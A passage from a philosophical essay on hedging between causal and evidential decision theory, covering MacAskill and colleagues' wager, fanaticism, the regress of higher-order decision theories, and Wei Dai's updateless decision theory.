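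Because of the wager, the even-stakes test with the $20 and $10 boxes is also fair only for someone who ignores distant agents or does not care about them. If the chooser gives her winnings to charity, and others like her do the same, more is at stake under EDT than under CDT.

### Opponents and evil twins

Correlations need not favour one-boxing. Some agents might tend to take two boxes when you take one, and others might choose as you do but want the opposite results. The evil twin described earlier, whose winnings undo the charity's work, is of the second kind. That case does not isolate the twin's effect, because EDT's margin is already below CDT's without the twin, at $9,600 against $10,000. The twin halves EDT's margin to $4,800. A second twin would reduce it to zero, and with five in total, EDT would favour two-boxing by $14,400.

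MacAskill and colleagues reply that if opposing agents greatly outnumber friendly ones, EDT recommends taking both boxes and the stakes under EDT are very high, so the chooser should still do what EDT recommends. Only a near-exact balance would leave the decision to CDT, and they think that would be a striking coincidence.

But EDT uses the chooser's own credences, so what matters is not whether there is a coincidence in the world. There may be far more friendly agents than opposing ones, or far fewer, but if she has no idea which, the possible good news and bad news cancel out and her choice gives her no evidence about the total. To restore the wager, its defenders need evidence of which way the balance tips.

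There is some reason to expect that, among agents whose decisions correlate with yours, more are friendly than opposing. MacAskill and colleagues regard it as an ordinary inductive inference that others resemble you, unless you have reason to think you are special. Evolution might also favour broadly similar ways of reasoning, and agents who reason alike may be more likely to share values. The evidence doesn't have to be strong. Among a million agents correlated at 1%, an expected split of 50.1% friendly to 49.9% opposing leaves a surplus of 2,000, which is more than enough for hedging to favour EDT for someone with 1% credence in it.

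That sensitivity is also a weakness, because an equally slight tilt the other way would reverse the advice. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* considers a chooser who cannot settle on precise odds. She gives 10% credence to non-causal influence, in which case an act's value could be anywhere from −5 × 10^50 to 10^51. If influence is only causal, the act's value is 10^20. Her overall estimate then runs from about −5 × 10^49 to 10^50, so the causal value, which she understands better, has almost no effect on it.

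### Cases in which EDT pays for good news

Some critics reject the wager at its first step, by giving EDT no credence. They cite XOR Blackmail, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. In this case, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A perfect predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The letter explains that he sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay. Once you have the letter, you can infer that you have termites if and only if you refuse. EDT therefore favours paying by $999,000, although paying has no effect on whether you have termites. CDT favours refusing by $1,000, and FDT also recommends refusing.

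The case is a good reason to doubt EDT, but giving EDT zero credence requires certainty that it is false. If such a case were enough for zero credence, CDT would hardly keep any either, given the button case and Betting on the Past. It is also hard to say which theory does better in a disputed case without first deciding how to evaluate acts, which is what the theories disagree about.

MacAskill and colleagues add that their argument also works for FDT, so a critic who abandons EDT for FDT still faces a wager. The FDT version may require agents to resemble each other more closely. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* notes that FDT has no clear formalisation, and that it is uncertain whether FDT covers agents who are only near-copies of each other. The 1,025 agents in the calculation above are much less alike than near-copies.

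XOR Blackmail is a bigger problem for hedging than for assigning credences. The stakes are 999 times as high under EDT as under CDT, so under MDT you should pay the blackmailer if your credence in EDT is above 0.1%. John's case is worse for hedging, because the credence required is even lower. If torture is as bad for him as losing $1 million, reducing its probability by 3.3 percentage points is worth about $33,000 under EDT, so under MDT he should pay his dollar if his credence in EDT is above about 1 in 33,000. Isaacs and Levinstein think he obviously shouldn't pay. If they are right, his case is a counterexample to MDT as well as to EDT.

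### Fanaticism

These verdicts are examples of fanaticism, a general problem in which a rule lets a tiny probability of an enormous gain decide what to do. With the table's figures, a billion weakly correlated agents are enough for EDT to determine the choice of someone who is 99.999% sure that CDT is correct.

*ECL potential objections and FAQ*, which defends co-operating with distant agents on evidential grounds, accepts that the charge of fanaticism applies to anyone who has very high credence in CDT and co-operates only because of the wager. It replies that such confidence in CDT is unjustified. It also distinguishes this case from having a small influence on each of many agents, which it doesn't regard as fanatical. A thousand independent 1% chances make it nearly certain that someone is affected, but whether EDT is correct is a single fact, so a 1% credence in EDT stays at 1% however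 many agents there are.

In ethics, defenders of maximising expected choiceworthiness have replied that whatever solves fanaticism for ordinary uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts this. One ordinary solution is to limit how much value an outcome can have, but Baker argues that a morally uncertain person can't rely on such a limit, because some of the theories she takes seriously are incompatible with it. Another proposal is to rescale the theories statistically, but he argues that this makes the rule insensitive to stakes. That would not help MDT, because the purpose of hedging is to be sensitive to stakes.

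CDT and EDT share one scale of value, so a chooser who is certain that value has a limit can apply that limit to both. This may still not stop the wager. If the limit makes each further life count for less in a world that already contains a great deal of value, it also reduces the value of the one life she would save by following CDT, so the ratio between the stakes could stay almost the same.

Fanaticism also threatens part of the evidence for hedging. MacAskill and colleagues repeat High-Stakes Predictor II in the wager paper and agree that the chooser should take both boxes, since a million lives are at stake according to CDT and only a stick of gum according to EDT. But if the predictor is perfect and the chooser cares about other people's gum, every correlated agent who faces the same problem raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. With enough of these agents, MDT recommends one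 box. MacAskill and colleagues could answer that readers don't have distant agents in mind when they judge the case. But then the intuition supports hedging only in a small world, not in the large one that the wager depends on.

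## The regress of higher-order theories and other objections to hedging

MDT assumes that what a person ought to do depends partly on how likely she thinks each decision theory is to be correct. Some philosophers deny this and hold that she ought simply to do what the correct theory recommends. MacAskill and colleagues leave the matter open, and argue in their wager only that *if* people ought to hedge, altruists should usually follow EDT.

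### Whether doubt about decision theory matters

Their simplest arguments use cases in which one theory is indifferent. Almost Equal Amounts is Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and $980,000 in the guaranteed box instead of $1,000.

EEV(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EEV(two boxes) = $980,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EDT is indifferent, while CDT favours taking both boxes by $980,000, so even someone with 90% credence in EDT has nothing to lose by taking both. In Empty Box, the guaranteed box contains nothing, so CDT is indifferent and EDT favours taking one box by $980,000. Even someone with 90% credence in CDT should therefore apparently take one. Neither theory alone supports taking both boxes in the first case and one in the second.

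These cases show at most that a less credible theory can break a tie, and a supporter of My Favourite Theory could add a tie-breaker without accepting hedging. Removing one dollar from the guaranteed box in Almost Equal Amounts gives a better test. EDT then favours taking one box by $1, and CDT favours taking both by $979,999. Under My Favourite Theory, someone with 90% credence in EDT should take one box, with or without the tie-breaker. Anyone who thinks this person should take both boxes has accepted hedging.

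MacAskill and colleagues give another argument based on Moral Newcomb, where EDT favours one box by 8.8 lives and CDT favours two boxes by one life. A time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory, with arguments that convince everyone. Reading it costs $5, and the chooser will forget its contents once she has decided. Whichever of the two theories is correct, paying $5 and then following it is worse by that theory's lights than following it immediately. So if she ought only to do what the correct theory recommends, she ought not to buy the book. MacAskill and colleagues think refusing would be reckless. MDT also recommends buying it. With 5% credence in EDT, she would take both boxes without the book, so a 5% chance of correcting an error worth 8.8 lives makes the book worth 0.44 expected lives.

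The opposing view is a form of normative externalism, on which the correct first-order norms bind people whatever they believe about norms. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress* (2024), attributes it to Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, who defend it mainly for ethics. Suppose that eating factory-farmed meat is permissible and slightly better for the eater. On this view, someone who has compelling arguments that it is a serious wrong ought to eat it anyway. In decision theory, the view implies that if CDT is correct, someone who doubts it and takes one box is making a mistake. An externalist could add that refusing the book reveals a careless character but is not itself a mistake.

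MacAskill argues in the thesis that such an "ought" gives too little guidance. A doctor thinks her patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug completely cures the first condition but kills a patient who has the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost cures either. One of the first two would work best, but she cannot know which, so in some sense she ought to give the third. MacAskill thinks that doubt about norms calls for a similar "ought". Externalists can agree about the drugs and reject the analogy, but they then have to explain why ignorance of facts, but not of norms, changes what a person ought to do.

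Tarsney thinks a case by Abelard Podgorski almost refutes externalism about first-order moral norms. In this case, you have equal credence in two moral theories and must choose between a safe option, worth 0, and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The first theory assigns 1 to one outcome and −2 to the other, while the second reverses these values. On either theory, the gamble has an expected value of −0.5. But you also know that the gamble will produce whichever outcome is worth 1 on the correct theory. The externalist tells you to choose the safe option, although you know the gamble is better. This argument does not carry over to CDT and EDT, because both assign the same value to each outcome.

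It is also hard to say what kind of "ought" MDT provides. In ethics, philosophers can say that the correct moral theory determines what a person *morally* ought to do, while her moral doubts affect what she *rationally* ought to do. But CDT and EDT are already theories of what is rational. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating causal and evidential utilitarianism as two moral theories, just as one might distinguish a risk-averse utilitarianism from one that is not. That might work for the altruist in their wager, but it does not help Susan or Paul, who are acting on their own preferences, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that it does not cover every case.

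### The regress

Suppose that doubt about first-order theories does matter. The arguments for MDT are also inconclusive, so a reasonable person should doubt it too. She then seems to need a third-order theory of how to act when she is unsure about second-order ones. She should doubt that theory as well, and so on without end.

Doubt at this level would matter less if every plausible second-order theory endorsed hedging, but My Favourite Theory forbids it, and MacAskill and colleagues accept that the theory deserves more than zero credence. They call the regress a major challenge and assume for the purposes of their paper that it has a solution. MacAskill was more confident in the abstract of his LessWrong post, where he accepted that there is a regress but denied that it is vicious.

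In the thesis, MacAskill reads the objection as a charge of arbitrariness. MDT takes account of doubt about first-order theories but not of doubt about itself, and if another level is added, the same problem recurs there. MacAskill replies that the charge applies equally to CDT and EDT, which take account of doubt about the world but not of doubt about decision theory. The only non-arbitrary stopping point would be to ignore all uncertainty and say that people should do whatever is actually best, which would mean giving up decision theory. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts CDT or EDT and objects only to MDT, but it gives no guidance to someone who doubts MDT.

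MacAskill's second reply helps her more. She can stop moving to higher-order theories once she reaches a level where all the theories she takes seriously agree, because she then knows what she ought to do. Causal and evidential MDT, for example, disagree only in contrived cases such as the Meta Newcomb Problem.

My Favourite Theory is a harder test, because it disagrees with MDT whenever hedging changes the decision. Suppose a chooser in Moral Newcomb has 20% credence in EDT and 80% in CDT. MDT favours one box by 0.2 × 8.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.96 lives. Under My Favourite Theory she follows CDT, which favours two boxes by one life. (Using that margin for My Favourite Theory is an assumption, since the rule only determines which theory to follow.) Now suppose she has 60% credence in MDT and 40% in My Favourite Theory, and the same credences in the corresponding rules at every higher level. Hedging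 between the two second-order theories favours one box by 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.176 lives. Following her favourite second-order theory means following MDT, which also favours one box, so both third-order rules agree and she can stop there.

If she has only 40% credence in MDT, both third-order rules favour two boxes. With higher stakes, it takes more levels to reach this result, but the result is the same. Suppose she takes account of a million weakly correlated agents, which raises EDT's margin to about 88,000 lives, and has 10% credence in hedging at every level. The table shows how far the hedging rule at each level favours one box. My Favourite Theory favours two boxes by one life at every level.

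| Order of theory | Hedging favours one box by |
|---|---|
| Second | 17,599 lives |
| Third | 1,759 lives |
| Fourth | 175 lives |
| Fifth | 16.6 lives |
| Sixth | 0.76 lives |
| Seventh | −0.82 lives |

From the seventh level on, she should take two boxes under both rules, so on these assumptions the regress ends. But someone who finds My Favourite Theory more credible than hedging at every level will not accept the wager, however much is at stake under EDT.

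### A case that never settles

MacAskill accepts that the theories will sometimes fail to agree, and gives an example in an appendix to the thesis. Sophie is unsure how to respond to doubt about first-order theories. She has 18/23 credence in Risk Neutral, the rule of maximising expected value across them, and 5/23 in Risk Averse, the rule of maximising the expected *square root* of an act's advantage over the worst option. She has the same credences in the corresponding rules at every higher level.

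Risk Neutral favours act A by 1, and Risk Averse favours act B by 4. The next level up gives these values:

Risk Neutral: A = 18/23 × 1 = 18/23, and B = 5/23 × 4 = 20/23

Risk Averse: A = 18/23 × √1 = 18/23, and B = 5/23 × √4 = 10/23

Risk Neutral now favours B by 2/23 and Risk Averse favours A by 8/23. MacAskill rescales these margins to 1 and 4, the same numbers as before but with the acts swapped. The acts swap again at the next level up, and at every level after that. This happens because following a cautious theory is itself a gamble for someone who thinks the theory is probably wrong.

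MacAskill concludes that in such cases there is no fact about which act is most rational, though there may still be facts about what Sophie ought *not* to do. This does not trouble him, since many philosophers already believe that some values cannot be compared. The result is tolerable if such cases are rare.

The example depends on the choice of unit. If the same values are expressed in units a hundredth of the size, the initial margins are 100 and 400. One level up, Risk Neutral favours B by about 8.7 and Risk Averse favours A by only about 3.5, because taking square roots shrinks large numbers more than small ones. At the next level both rules favour B, and the oscillation stops. A change of unit should not affect what is rational, so Risk Averse is incomplete until someone specifies the unit.

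### Sepielli's orders of rationality

Andrew Sepielli commented under MacAskill's post that he had just published a paper on this topic in *Noûs*. The paper distinguishes orders of rationality. An act can be rational relative to a person's beliefs about what she has reason to do, and rational at a higher order relative to her beliefs about rationality at the order below. Sepielli suspected that each step up would permanently eliminate some of her options, but left the proof for later work. In MacAskill's example, no number of steps eliminates either act. Tarsney suggests that the paper might instead be read as allowing the orders to conflict, with no further "ought" to settle the conflict. This reading avoids the regress, but a person would still not know which act to choose.

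In another article, Sepielli distinguishes conscious uncertainty, which comes with a feeling of directionlessness, from a mere disposition to doubt. Someone who would not bet her life on how a guitar is strung can still play a chord without hesitating. Likewise, a person might act on a rule without consciously questioning it, even if she would not claim to be certain of it. Sepielli concedes that this explains how people can act, but not why it isn't reckless to do so. He concludes, more modestly, that an unsupported leap is less bad at a higher level than at a lower one. Tarsney finds this plausible for people with limited time to think, but it is less plausible that a perfect reasoner could never fully satisfy the demands of rationality.

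### When higher levels converge

Tarsney discusses Philip Trammell's 2021 proof that, under certain conditions, the levels converge on a single value for each act. At each level, a person must take only finitely many theories seriously. Each theory must assign every act a value on a common scale. If the theories below a given theory assign an act different values, that theory must assign the act a value strictly between the lowest and the highest.

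In an invented example, a risky act is worth 100 according to one first-order theory and 0 according to another, and the chooser finds the two theories equally credible. A safe act is worth 40 according to both. At every higher level, she has 80% credence in an averaging rule and 20% in a cautious rule, which values an act halfway between its average and its lowest value. The table shows how the two rules value the risky act.

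| Order of theory | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 50 | 25 |
| Third | 45 | 35 |
| Fourth | 43 | 39 |
| Fifth | 42.2 | 40.6 |

The values approach 41.7. By the fifth level both rules prefer the risky act to the safe one, so she can act without knowing which rule is correct. In general, without further assumptions, Trammell's conditions guarantee convergence only if the hierarchy continues beyond every finite level.

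Convergence doesn't guarantee a sensible answer if one of the rules doesn't compromise between values. Suppose the chooser has 99% credence in the averaging rule and 1% in a rule that values each act at its lowest value. The second rule always values the risky act at 0, so the averaging rule's value for that act falls by 1% at each level. By the 25th level it is below 40, so she should choose the safe act because of a rule she is 99% sure is wrong. If she also has some credence in a rule that values each act at its highest value, the two extreme rules give different values at every level. This is a better example than Sophie's of a case that never settles, because it doesn't depend on the unit.

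Tarsney objects that Trammell's conditions exclude theories people defend. My Favourite Theory, for example, does not compromise between theories, and many moral theories do not assign numerical values. Arguably, a perfect reasoner should also take infinitely many theories seriously.

### A norm that binds regardless of belief

Tarsney instead concludes from the regress that at least one norm must bind a reasoner whatever she believes about it. He considers a reasoner who has unlimited time and makes no logical mistakes but is not certain which norms are correct. If a norm binds her only once she has settled her doubts about it, and she has doubts at every level, then nothing she could do is rationally permissible, which Tarsney takes to be absurd.

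A second argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a norm binds only people who give it at least 50% credence. Someone who is 47% confident that she is rationally required to do something could then infer with certainty that she is not required to do it. It would be strange if a person could settle what rationality requires just by examining her own confidence.

Tarsney chooses the enkratic principle as the norm, which in its basic form requires a person to do what she believes she objectively ought to do. Tarsney extends it to cases of doubt by requiring her to maximise expected choiceworthiness, the rule on which MacAskill modelled MDT. The principle applies even to people who reject it, so no third-order theory is needed.

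This would rescue hedging in ethics but not MDT. According to Tarsney, what a person rationally ought to do depends on her beliefs about her *objective reasons* (the considerations that actually count for or against an act), not on her beliefs about rationality. CDT and EDT disagree about what it is rational to do given one's beliefs and values, so on this view her credences in the two theories should make no difference. The principle also does not settle Newcomb's problem, since expected choiceworthiness can be calculated either causally or evidentially.

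A defender of MDT could accept Tarsney's argument for a binding norm and say that the norm is MDT. She would then have to explain why doubt about CDT and EDT affects what a person ought to do, but doubt about MDT does not. Tarsney's principle has a simpler rationale, that people should respond to what they think counts in favour of their acts.

### What makes a decision theory correct

All these responses except strict externalism about first-order norms need credences in theories, and credence in a theory makes sense only if the theory could be correct. Defining the correct theory as the one that best serves a person's goals doesn't decide between CDT and EDT, because each best serves those goals by its own standard. After the predictor has filled the boxes, adopting CDT causes a chooser to be $1,000 richer, while adopting EDT is evidence that she will be much richer.

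If no neutral test exists, philosophers might still discover the answer by other means, as in the example of the $5 book. Or preferring one theory to the other might be more like a taste. A person could then give some weight to both, as Nozick proposed, but the weights would not measure how likely each theory is to be correct, and the book would have no answer to reveal.

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the problem as one of design. The reader imagines being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code, and asks what that code should have been. Dai's answer became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). The algorithm considers every program it cares about that might run it, and chooses the output with the best expected results across all of them, including those that conflict with its observations.

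Dai illustrates this with Counterfactual Mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on heads. An algorithm that pays on heads gains 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so UDT recommends paying even after the coin has landed heads. CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money once the agent has updated on the result.

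The design question isn't a neutral test either. A causal decision theorist could build a machine that pays, because the design affects what the predictor will do, and still think it irrational for someone who has already seen heads to pay. In the LessWrong thread, MacAskill replied to a question by saying that UDT is a first-order theory, which makes it another candidate for the set of theories to hedge between.

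In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai doubts whether UDT is on the right track and lists problems it raises. In one, a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents meet in random pairs, without knowing each other's type, to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both co-operate than if both defect. If the UDT agents co-operate because most of their partners reason as they do, the CDT agents can defect and do better than the UDT agents. Suppose mutual co-operation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. If 90% of the population follows UDT, a UDT agent averages 1.8 and a CDT agent averages 2.8. Which theory earns its followers more therefore depends partly on which theories the other players follow.

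Dai describes most of the listed problems as wide open, and has largely given up decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. If Dai is right, a careful hedger should reserve some credence for theories that nobody has yet formulated. MDT cannot include them in its sum, because it needs a value for each act according to each theory.
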